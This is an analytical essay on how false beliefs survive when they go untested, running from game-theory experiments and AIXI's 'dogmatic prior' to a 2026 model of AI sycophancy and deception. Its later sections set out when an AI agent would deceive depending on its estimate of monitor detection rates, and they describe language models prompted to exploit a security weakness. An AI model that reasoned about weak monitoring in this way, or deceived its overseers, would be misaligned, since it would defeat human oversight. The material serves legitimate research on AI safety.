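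Such an error can arise without any belief in magic. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, three players move in turn, and each can pass or drop out. If all three pass, each gets 2. Otherwise, the player who drops out gets 1 and the others get nothing. The third player would always pass, but the second wrongly expects her to drop out, so he would drop out himself. The first player knows this and drops out immediately. If he occasionally passes to test the second player, he sees him drop out as expected. The second player so rarely gets a turn that he has little reason to test the third, so all three miss the better outcome.

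### What people do in the laboratory

In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) tested whether people settle into an equilibrium that rests on a wrong belief. Students played 120 rounds as either senders or receivers, with a new random partner each round. A sender was either red or blue, and chose to stay out for $15 or go in. If he went in, the receiver, who could not see his colour, picked a square or a triangle. A red sender earned more than $15 either way. A blue sender earned $18 if the receiver picked the square and $5 if she picked the triangle, so he should go in only if he thought the chance of a square was above 10/13.

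The senders did not know the receivers' payoffs, so they had to go in to learn what receivers would do. Some senders drew a new colour every round. They had good reason to go in when they were red, and by doing so they also learned what would happen when they were blue. Other senders kept one colour throughout, so a permanently blue sender who stayed out never saw a receiver's choice.

In the last 20 rounds, receivers picked the square more than 95 per cent of the time. Going in would have earned a blue sender about $17.40 on average, yet 49 per cent of the permanently blue senders stayed out in all 20. Among senders whose colour changed, 33 per cent stayed out whenever they were blue. Nearly all the permanently blue senders who settled on staying out had gathered very little information.

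The difference between the groups is good evidence that missing feedback keeps some people in the worse option, but missing feedback explains only part of the 49 per cent. The senders in the other group had seen many squares, and a third of them still stayed out. Fudenberg and Vespa attribute some of those choices to a dislike of the remaining risk of getting $5. They did not ask participants what they believed, in case the question changed how participants played.

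Testing also cost little, because the experimenters paid each student for one randomly chosen round, so a single disappointing entry cost at most about 8 cents on average. Many students still gathered very little information, which suggests that real learners may experiment less than the patient players in the theory. The senders' error, like the belief about lightning, was only one step from the path of play. The experiment therefore shows that such errors can last for 120 rounds, but it doesn't test the claim that errors two steps away last longer.

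Bargaining experiments give a rougher measure. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, often $10, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. A responder who refuses an offer knows what she is giving up, but a proposer never learns how the responder would have answered a different offer. In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book for general readers, Levine puts responders' losses at 34 cents per game and proposers' losses at 63 cents, using data from players who had only ten games to learn. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, put proposers' losses at three to five times responders' losses. Both figures for proposers are upper limits on what ignorance costs them, because some may offer more than they need to out of fairness.

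### Accidents, outsiders and talk

Real people make mistakes, and some break rules whatever they believe. If players made every possible move by accident in some fixed share of cases, witnesses would keep seeing what happens after a lie, and the false belief could not last. Fudenberg and Levine accept this but show that the belief can survive if mistakes and rule-breaking are rare enough. More frequent crimes matter because they give the witness more chances to benefit from what she learns. In the example, with one crime in a thousand periods, the future would have to be worth more than 21,000 times the present before she tested the river. If the crime rate stays fixed while people become ever more patient, the superstition eventually collapses.

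Accidents also have to provide evidence about the action being avoided. Levine describes a government that wrongly believes low inflation causes high unemployment, and so keeps inflation high. Inflation sometimes falls by accident, which gives the government some evidence about how low inflation affects unemployment. Levine credits a learning model by the economists Sargent, Williams and Zha with explaining how American policymakers eventually brought inflation down, and why it took them so long.

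In an example from Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 article, by contrast, accidents support the false belief. Two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor, and occasionally one refuses by accident. The investor then puts everything into the other country, so refusing looks disastrous. If both refused, he would still invest in both, and total welfare in each country would rise from 3 to 4, but accidents in which only one country refuses can't reveal this.

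An outsider who has never feared the river would lie as soon as it suited her. She would learn the truth, but in the model nobody else would see what she had learned. Her lies would still matter to the suspects. A few such outsiders would change very little, but with the payoffs above, crime becomes worthwhile once more than three witnesses in seven lie. Crimes would then become common, the remaining believers would have to testify often, and testing the river would become worthwhile for them.

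A witness who can arrange the crime herself threatens the belief more, because she controls how often she can use what she learns. Fudenberg and Levine exclude this case, giving the example of a doctor who murders his wife and blames a stranger. They add that people will suspect anyone who repeatedly appears as a witness to serious crimes, which again limits the value of learning to lie.

The most promising remedy is for people to share what they have seen. In a model by Block, Fudenberg and Levine, people who have information about others and long enough memories end up close to a Nash equilibrium. That would be enough to end belief in the lightning story, but not by itself the river belief, because "no crime" is a Nash equilibrium in the river game.

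To correct the belief, people would have to share the results of false accusations in particular, but an onlooker cannot recognise one. If she sees a man drown, she takes it as a sign of his guilt. The liar knows better but has good reason to keep quiet. The innocent man knows too, but if he drowns he can't tell anyone, and if he survives, his story supports the belief. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, find a related difficulty in a more general model. When people see the results of others' choices but not the choices themselves, learning can fail because they don't know what produced each result. Open talk would correct the river belief only if people could establish guilt some other way, such as through a later confession by the real culprit.

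Ordeals may also have lasted for a different reason. *Trial by Ordeal* (2010), a post on the blog The Big Questions, describes an account in which guilty defendants confess to avoid trial by boiling water and innocent ones choose it. The priests then cheat, for example by using tepid water, so everyone who takes the ordeal passes, as the community expects. Here too, nobody sees what would happen to a guilty person who put a hand in the pot. But belief in this ordeal depends on the priests' cheating, because if they used actually boiling water, the community would see innocent people burned.

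## The dogmatic prior: a universal learner that never tests its fear

The Babylonian witness might have learned the truth about the river by telling a single lie, and a few trips could have changed the commuter's mind about the tunnel. Neither had considered many hypotheses, and the witness had little to gain from a test. Theorists have defined a more capable learner that can also hold a false belief for ever, even though it considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, reasons without error and takes full account of what each action could teach it.

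### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. No computer could work out its choices exactly, so it serves only as a theoretical standard. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses, called *environments*, are rules that give the probability of each observation and reward based on the action AIXI has just taken and everything that happened before.

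AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can describe and gives more prior weight to simpler ones. If the shortest program for an environment is n bits long, the weight is about 2^−n, so each additional bit halves it. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action that maximises its expected future reward, discounting later rewards. The *value* of a policy is the discounted reward an agent can expect from it, divided by the most that any agent could receive. A policy that earns a reward of 1 on a random half of all steps therefore has a value of 0.5.

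### What AIXI is certain to learn

If the true environment is among those AIXI considers, its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. Theorists call this *on-policy convergence*. Hutter proved an early form of the result, and Leike (2016) proved a stronger one in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

The proof turns the problem into one of predicting a sequence. An environment alone does not determine how likely a history is, because that also depends on what the agent does. But once we fix a policy π, each environment ν gives a definite probability ν^π(h) to every history h of actions, observations and rewards. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the prior, is AIXI's own probability ξ^π(h). If μ is the true environment and w is its prior weight, then for every history

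ξ^π(h) ≥ w · μ^π(h)

This is the inequality behind the limit on a Bayesian mixture's total log loss. It means AIXI never gives probability zero to anything that might happen. A theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then ensures that AIXI's probabilities for the whole future come arbitrarily close to the true ones as the history grows. The value of π is an average over those futures, so AIXI's estimate of it also converges.

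All these probabilities concern histories that π generates. If AIXI had followed another policy, it would have seen a different sequence, and the theorem would have guaranteed accurate predictions about that sequence instead. AIXI can therefore accurately predict the reward it will get by continuing to follow π and still be wrong about what it would get by doing anything else.

### Building the dogmatic prior

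Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this error can be permanent and almost as large as the scale of values allows. They constructed a *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI stick to a policy chosen in advance. Their original proof uses a single twin for the whole mixture of environments. Leike's thesis gives an easier-to-follow version with a twin for every environment.

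Suppose AIXI has two buttons. In the true environment, the left button gives a reward of 1 on a random half of presses, and the right button gives 1 on every press. The chosen policy is to press left every time.

Each environment has a twin that produces every observation and reward with the same probability as the original, as long as AIXI follows the policy. After the first deviation, the twin gives zero reward forever, whatever AIXI does next. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". A program for a twin only has to run the original environment and compare each action with the policy, so every twin is already among AIXI's hypotheses.

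The second step is to move 99 per cent of each environment's weight to its twin. Every environment still has some weight, so AIXI considers everything it considered before, and on-policy convergence still holds.

AIXI now starts pressing the left button. It learns that the button gives a reward about half the time, and it shifts weight away from environments that predicted some other rate. But an environment and its twin assign the same probability to every result of pressing left, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. After a million presses, the twins still have 99 per cent of the total weight.

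| AIXI's plan | Value in the ordinary environments (weight 0.01) | Value in the twins (weight 0.99) | Value AIXI expects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch to right | at most 1 | 0 | at most 0.01 | 1 |

AIXI's expected reward from deviating is at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, so it never switches from a policy worth 0.5. It misses half the available reward forever, even though all its predictions about the left button are correct.

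The limit of 0.01 already includes the value of anything AIXI might learn by deviating. Information is useful only through the later rewards it leads to, and the calculation allows for the maximum reward on every later step. Greater patience led young men to test the story about lightning, but it doesn't lead AIXI to test its belief. In hell the loss recurs in every later period, so a longer horizon increases the possible loss as fast as the possible gain.

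In its general form, the theorem covers any deterministic policy that a computer can carry out and any threshold ε above zero, however small. For each such pair there is a prior, with some weight on every environment, under which the policy's next action is the only optimal one whenever two conditions hold:

- AIXI has followed the policy on every step so far.
- Under the original prior, updated on the history so far, the policy has a value above ε.

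If the left button broke and AIXI learned that pressing it would hardly ever bring a reward again, the theorem's second condition would fail. AIXI would then have almost nothing to lose by pressing the right button and might do so, and the first reward would refute every twin. The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum.

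A policy can meet the conditions and still be worse than guessing. Suppose AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow it and be right a third of the time, while coin tosses would be right half the time. An agent that cared only about its next reward would deviate from this policy once it had learned the sequence, because it would have nothing to lose on the steps where the policy was about to give a wrong answer.

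AIXI would also be safe from the dogmatic prior if it considered only environments in which every mistake is reversible. Leike and Hutter point to *ergodic Markov decision processes*, in which the agent is always in one of a set of states and eventually gets from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. This rules out hell, which the agent can never leave. A Bayesian agent that considers only ergodic processes, and plans ever further ahead, comes to act optimally.

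### Is the prior too contrived to matter?

Nobody would give AIXI a dogmatic prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter themselves regard their construction as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural prior would be. AIXI's weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. Formally, choosing a language means choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The dogmatic prior corresponds to a machine on which the twins have the shorter programs.

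The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction, because it changes the number of errors a predictor makes on any computable sequence by at most a constant. No such guarantee exists for AIXI. With 1 per cent of the weight on the ordinary environments, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run any program as the original machine would. A predictor with this handicap would incur at most 7 extra bits of log loss in total, whereas the agent with two buttons loses half its reward on every step.

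Accepting only machines that translate easily to and from a standard machine would not exclude a dogmatic machine whose policy is as simple as doing nothing, because the policy description needed to translate from it to the original machine is short. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight all machines neutrally, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found that the distribution he needed does not exist. The same arbitrariness affects a measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's value over all environments. On a suitably chosen machine, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

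But the theorem shows only that bad priors exist. Unless someone has rigged the machine, the program for a twin has to specify the policy and the punishment as well as the environment. If that takes 20 extra bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the environment's weight, and the threat hardly affects AIXI's choice. There is also an opposite twin, with a program of about the same length, that pays the maximum reward forever after a deviation. Leike and Hutter's result counts most against the idea that considering every hypothesis is enough protection. A prior can also do harm without being extreme. In the two-button example, AIXI keeps pressing left if the twins have more than half the weight.

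### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Leike's thesis also contains a remedy, *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, instead of averaging over all of them. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. Each period has to be long enough to cover nearly all of the agent's discounted future reward. If a reward loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, 459 steps cover 99 per cent of the total.

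Suppose the agent with two buttons has narrowed its hypotheses down to the true environment and its twin. Each draw has a 1 per cent chance of picking the true environment. When that happens, the agent presses the right button and receives a reward. Under the twin, no reward can follow a deviation, so that one press refutes the twin. The chance that the agent still hasn't pressed the right button after 500 draws is less than 1 per cent.

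Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to the optimal value in any environment the agent considers. But "optimal" here means the best that any policy could do *from the agent's current position*. If the right button really led to hell, the agent would still press it sooner or later, and would then count as optimal because no policy can earn more than zero in hell. Leike also derives a stronger guarantee, that the agent's average reward approaches that of the best policy followed from the start, but only for environments that allow recovery from mistakes.

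### What thorough exploration costs

Other exploration methods have the same problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

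The proof relies on the opposite twins. Suppose the agent would walk along a cliff edge ten times and never again. Some computable environment matches the true one until an eleventh walk, then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent has seen nothing that rules this environment out, and it has to be asymptotically optimal there too, so it must walk along the edge again. The same argument applies after every later walk. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries everything infinitely often, as long as it has the chance. If each walk carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the agent has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 of them, and that chance falls towards zero as the walks continue.

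Cohen and colleagues class Thompson sampling as *weakly* asymptotically optimal, because its gap from optimal performance shrinks to zero only on average over time. For such agents they prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities for destruction may continue, but the share of the agent's steps that present them falls to zero. Neither theorem specifies when the disaster would happen, and both concern agents whose optimality guarantee covers every computable environment. An agent with a more modest aim can avoid trying dangerous actions.

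AIXI does not have this guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, given their result. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, although it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

A Bayesian agent can stop exploring even without a dogmatic prior, as Rothschild's shop does. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though that step may never come. Trying the uncertain action is worthwhile at the start, but after a failed attempt at step 100 the agent never tries it again, so it will not find out if the action starts giving 1 at step 200.

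Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does, and the probability of a handover falls to zero over time. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. The mentor's habits determine which of Mentee's beliefs are tested. If the mentor also presses only the left button, a Mentee with the dogmatic prior will never press the right one.

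### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

AIXI has beliefs about its environment but none about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies *embedded* agents, whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. An embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

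Proposition 4.29 of the same work shows that an agent can model itself and still fail to notice that its own policy keeps it from observing something. For any environment with any number of agents, and any deterministic policies assigned to them, however bad, there are beliefs under which every agent's policy is the best response and nothing the agents observe ever contradicts those beliefs. The proposition holds for embedded agents and for ordinary ones like AIXI, because both can keep expecting catastrophe from any deviation. An ordinary agent has to believe that pressing the right button would *cause* the catastrophe, while an embedded agent could instead believe that pressing it would be a sign of living in a catastrophic universe.

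The proposition depends on the agents' uncertainty about their rewards. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved that ordinary agents who know the payoffs of a repeated game and see every move will play as they would in some Nash equilibrium, provided nothing contradicts their beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues show that the equivalent result for embedded agents fails even in these games.

A false belief that escapes testing can also be useful. In one example, two ordinary Bayesian agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round and gives substantial weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies its move. If that weight is high enough, both cooperate, and each sees the other cooperate, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is false, because neither agent's choice affects the other's. One defection would expose it, but neither agent defects because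 defecting looks like a mistake under the hypothesis. Both therefore keep earning more than they would if they knew the truth.

Meulemans and colleagues conclude that embedded agents need to explore more actively, and they mention Thompson sampling as a model to adapt. In a universe with traps, that exploration would expose agents to the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe.

### The price of caution in a trap bandit

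The value of caution depends on how likely the trap is. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured this with a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 on 70 per cent of pulls and the other on 30 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often is also a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. A safe world has no trap. The published losses correspond to runs of 100 rounds with a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 on each pull of the trapped arm.

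The experiment compares two Bayesian agents with an *infra-Bayesian* one. One Bayesian agent is "greedy" and takes the arm with the higher expected reward, while the other uses Thompson sampling. Both start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives a reward more often, but it assigns no probability to whether the world is risky. Instead, it considers both possibilities and takes the arm with the higher expected reward in the worst case.

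*Regret* in the table is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
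| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with the wrong prior. The greedy agent with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe, which has a 63 per cent chance of happening within 100 pulls. Thompson sampling barely helps, because an agent that starts with a 1 per cent probability of being in a risky world seldom samples one. The test is severe, though, because the wrong prior understates the odds of a risky world by a factor of almost 10,000.

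In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent has a median regret of 39.6. The most it can lose without a catastrophe is 40, by pulling the worse arm on all 100 rounds. That arm has the same reward rate in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it gives no evidence about whether the other arm is a trap. The agent's caution therefore lasts for the same reason as AIXI's obedience to the dogmatic prior, although here the designers chose the caution. On any single pull, the worse arm has the higher expected reward only if the chance of a risky world is above 4 per cent.

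The trap in this experiment is also milder than AIXI's hell, because an agent that loses 1,000 can still switch arms and keep earning rewards. So even the Bayesian agents with the wrong prior learn from their first catastrophe.

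## A 2026 model of AI deception that rests on untested beliefs about detection

Real learners consider far fewer hypotheses than AIXI does. If all of those hypotheses are wrong, a learner can misjudge even the actions it takes every day. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic theory of such learners to explain why an AI system might keep deceiving people when honesty would earn it more reward. In its model, a system can also stay honest only because it overestimates the chance of detection.

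### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

The theory comes from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. They call a learner *misspecified* if the truth is not among its hypotheses. Bayes' rule can't lead such a learner to the truth, but it still shifts weight towards the hypothesis that predicts best. The measure of fit is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If Q(y) is the true probability of an outcome y, and Q_θ(y) is its probability under the hypothesis θ, then

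D(Q‖Q_θ) = sum over all y of Q(y) × log[Q(y)/Q_θ(y)]

This is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with θ instead of the true distribution. It is zero only if θ gives every outcome its true probability.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe a learner who tosses a fair coin but thinks the chance of heads must be 25, 30, 60 or 90 per cent. These hypotheses diverge from the true chance by 0.21, 0.13, 0.03 and 0.74 bits per toss respectively. The learner becomes certain of 60 per cent because it has the smallest divergence. A hundred tosses typically shift the odds in favour of 60 per cent over 30 per cent by a factor of about 800. If the only hypotheses are 25 and 75 per cent, they fit equally well, and the learner keeps swinging between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other.

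The learner's actions don't affect how the coin lands. When a learner chooses actions, the divergence for each action is weighted by how often the learner takes it, so an action it never takes doesn't count. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*), the learner's behaviour is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs put all their weight on the hypotheses that best fit the data its behaviour produces. The Babylonian witness is in a self-confirming equilibrium, a special case in which the truth is among the hypotheses.

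### When trying the other action is not enough

Xu and colleagues first apply the theory to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In their model, a system can agree with a mistaken user or correct him, and the user then approves or doesn't. The system assumes that the chance of approval if it agrees and the chance of approval if it corrects him add up to 100 per cent.

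Suppose that users really approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of correction 80 per cent of the time, but the system assumes that the two rates add up to 100 per cent. If it always agrees, it gets 60 per cent approval, infers that correction would get 40 per cent, and goes on agreeing. A few trips through the tunnel could have changed the commuter's mind, but this system would still favour agreement even if it corrected users in one conversation out of ten. The 80 per cent approval in those conversations would imply 20 per cent for agreement, so its best-fitting estimate for agreement would be 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 per cent, leaving 44 per cent for correction. The system would have to correct users in more than a quarter of its conversations before correction looked better.

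If users rarely approve of either agreement or correction, the system never stops switching between them. When agreement gets 30 per cent approval, the system infers that correction would get 70 per cent and switches to it. If correction then gets 40 per cent, the system infers that agreement would get 60 per cent and switches back.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six large language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Simulated users made false claims, for example that the earth is flat. The researchers instructed each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to consult a record of its last ten choices and scores. They varied the two chances of approval over a 10 × 10 grid and did ten runs of 50 rounds at each point.

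When users approved of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time, the median rate of agreement was close to zero for all six models. Runs varied widely when both kinds of approval were common, and models switched between correcting and agreeing most often when both were rare. These patterns fit the theory, but a model that repeated a response after approval and switched when approval didn't come would also switch most when approval was rare. The results therefore don't show that the models assume the chances of approval for correction and for agreement add up to 100 per cent.

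### The deception model

In the model of deception, honesty always earns 10. Deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if someone detects it. (These are the payoffs from the experiments.) An agent that puts the chance of detection at θ expects deception to earn

100 × (1 − θ) − 100 × θ = 100 − 200θ

This is more than 10 only if θ is below 0.45, so the agent deceives if it thinks the chance of detection is under 45 per cent. For other payoffs, the critical value of θ is (success − honesty)/(success − failure).

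The agent doesn't know the true chance of being caught and can believe only values within a certain range. As long as it is honest, it gets no data about detection, so every value in the range fits its record equally well. If it keeps deceiving, it settles on the value in its range that is closest to the true rate. Suppose the monitors catch 70 per cent of deceptions, so that deception loses 40 on average.

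An *overconfident* agent can only believe that its chance of being caught is between 0 and 10 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, it expects deception to earn 80 a round, so it deceives. The monitors catch it seven times in ten, and its estimate rises to 10 per cent, the highest value it can believe. It therefore keeps deceiving forever, losing an average of 40 a round while expecting to gain 80.

A *conflicted* agent can hold any estimate of the chance of detection from 10 to 60 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, it expects deception to earn 60 and tries it. Its estimate rises towards 60 per cent, and it stops deceiving once the estimate passes 45. If it starts at 50 per cent, it expects deception to earn nothing, so it is honest from the beginning and its estimate never changes.

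A *pessimistic* agent can only believe that the chance of detection is between 90 and 100 per cent. It expects to lose at least 80 by deceiving, so it never deceives.

The table compares these results with what would happen if the monitors caught only 5 per cent of deceptions, so that deception earned 90 on average.

| Agent | Monitors catch 70% | Monitors catch 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (0–10%) | Always deceives | Always deceives |
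| Conflicted (10–60%), starting at 20% | Deceives, then stops | Always deceives |
| Conflicted (10–60%), starting at 50% | Always honest | Always honest |
| Pessimistic (90–100%) | Always honest | Always honest |

Only the conflicted agent's behaviour depends on missing evidence. The overconfident agent has plenty of evidence that it is wrong, but none of its hypotheses fits that evidence. The pessimistic agent would stay honest even after a hundred accidental deceptions that nobody noticed, because its estimate of the chance of detection can't fall below 90 per cent.

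Xu and colleagues also argue that deception can persist in a conflicted agent when the monitors catch 70 per cent of it. They rely on *Berk–Nash rationalizability*, which Esponda and Pouzo (2025) define in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to the largest set in which every action is optimal under some belief that best fits the results of actions in the set. For the conflicted agent, the set includes deception, because an optimistic belief fits a record of pure honesty as well as any other belief.

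But Esponda and Pouzo prove only that the set contains every action a learner takes infinitely often, not that a learner will keep taking every action in the set. A conflicted Bayesian agent that remembers its past couldn't deceive forever. Repeated detection would raise its estimate of the chance of detection above 45 per cent, and once it became honest, it would get no new evidence to lower that estimate.

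### Honest because of an untested fear

The conflicted agent that starts at 50 per cent is honest even when the monitors catch almost nobody. An agent with the truth among its hypotheses could also make this mistake. It might think that the monitors catch either 20 or 60 per cent of deceptions, and favour 60 per cent by four to one. Its average estimate would then be 52 per cent, so it would expect deception to lose 4 a round and stay honest. If the true figure is 20 per cent, deception would earn 60 a round.

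Two undetected deceptions would be enough to end this agent's honesty, and the chance that both go undetected is 64 per cent. The first would lower its odds to two to one and its estimate of the chance of detection to 47 per cent. The second would lower the estimate to 40 per cent, and deception would then look better to the agent than honesty. Until then, developers would see the same perfect record from this agent as from one that valued honesty for its own sake.

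Exploration would have helped the commuter, but here it would remove the agent's only reason to behave well. An agent using Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, would deceive in one round out of five from the start. Even an agent that never explores could stop being deterred if it read an accurate account of how rarely the monitors catch deception.

### Six language models in a security game

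To test the deception model, Xu and colleagues had the same six language models play a game with two options, "EXPLOIT" and "REPORT". Exploiting a security weakness earned 100 points, or lost 100 if the system caught the model, while reporting always earned 10. They varied the true chance of detection from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and ran each version ten times for 50 rounds. They measured how often the model exploited the weakness in the last 20 rounds.

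The researchers induced beliefs about detection with the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before it starts work. One prompt cast the model as a hacker who put the risk of detection below 10 per cent and would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". Another cast it as a cautious security researcher who put the risk above 90 per cent, and included the line "Safety is your highest priority." A third instructed the model to use the detection rate it had observed but keep its estimate between 10 and 60 per cent.

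All six models followed the predicted pattern. With the hacker prompt, they exploited nearly every time, even when detection was certain and exploiting in all 50 rounds would lose 5,000 points, while honest play would gain 500. With the cautious prompt, they almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. With the third prompt, they exploited less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely when it was above 45 per cent.

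Xu and colleagues treat these results as confirmation that an agent's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe. But the hacker prompt included an instruction not to learn from failure, so the models' persistence mainly shows that they followed it. The cautious prompt changed the goal as well as the belief, and a model that put safety first might choose to report no matter what risk it expected. A better test would be to give a model only the initial estimate, let it learn freely, and see whether it stayed honest.

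The gradual decline under the third prompt may also have a simpler explanation. Each model saw only its last ten rounds, so after ten honest rounds it had no data for calculating a detection rate. Ten rounds are also a small sample. If the true risk is 50 per cent, ten attempts lead to four or fewer detections 38 per cent of the time, and the observed rate then makes exploiting look worthwhile.

The experiment shows that a sentence in a prompt can outweigh ten recorded failures, which matters for anyone who deploys an AI agent with such instructions. It is much weaker evidence about what a system comes to believe during training, because the models' parameters never changed and nobody knows whether training gives a language model a fixed range of beliefs about detection. The models also had no one to mislead in the game, so "deception" here means taking a risky, forbidden option.

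### Building the fear in

Xu and colleagues propose to make AI systems safe by limiting what they can believe, which they call *Subjective Model Engineering*. One version would add a separate component that assesses risk and can never output a chance of failure below a set minimum. Developers could also add more examples of failure and caution to the training data, or find the internal circuits that represent the chance of detection and disable or clamp them. The experiments did not test any of these methods.

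Even a perfect limit on beliefs would prevent deception only when the reward for it was small enough. The pessimistic agent is honest because the critical value, 45 per cent, is below its minimum estimate of 90 per cent. If a successful deception earned more than 1,000 instead of 100, the critical value would be above 90 per cent, and the agent could come to believe that deception was worthwhile.

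Penalties matter for the same reason, although Xu and colleagues list among their main findings that deception depends on the agent's possible beliefs rather than on the size of penalties. Under their formula, a penalty above 800 would bring the critical value below 10 per cent. The overconfident agent could then learn to stop, because its highest possible estimate would be high enough to deter it.

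A built-in fear has a further cost. An agent that can't believe in weak monitoring can't warn its developers when their monitoring is weak.

### When wrong hypotheses compete

Thompson sampling eventually finds the best available action if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study what happens if it isn't. Their agent has two options and two hypotheses that disagree about which option is better.

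Suppose a shop's true average takings are 1 at a high price and 2 at a low price. One hypothesis predicts 1 at the high price and 0 at the low one, and the other predicts 0 and 2. Each is right only about the price at which it predicts higher takings. The shop tries both prices at first, but the results at each price tend to favour the hypothesis that is right about that price. Eventually the shop becomes certain of one hypothesis, and chance determines which. If it settles on the high price, it earns on average 1 less in every later period than it would at the low price, because it stops trying the low price as its confidence grows.

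Dai and colleagues call this case *self-confirming*. If one hypothesis fits the data better at both prices, the agent comes to believe it regardless of what it believed at first. In the *self-defeating* case, charging either price produces evidence for the hypothesis under which the other would be better, so the agent keeps changing its mind however much data it collects.

This endless switching can happen without random exploration. In an example from *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), an agent always takes the action it expects to be best, taking into account what it might learn. It can choose left or right, and each succeeds half the time. One hypothesis gives right a 75 per cent chance of success and left 50 per cent, while the other reverses the figures. When the agent keeps choosing right, it succeeds only half the time, which supports the hypothesis that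 left is better. It switches to left, but that also succeeds only half the time, which supports the first hypothesis and sends the agent back to right.

### Evidence that no hypothesis allows

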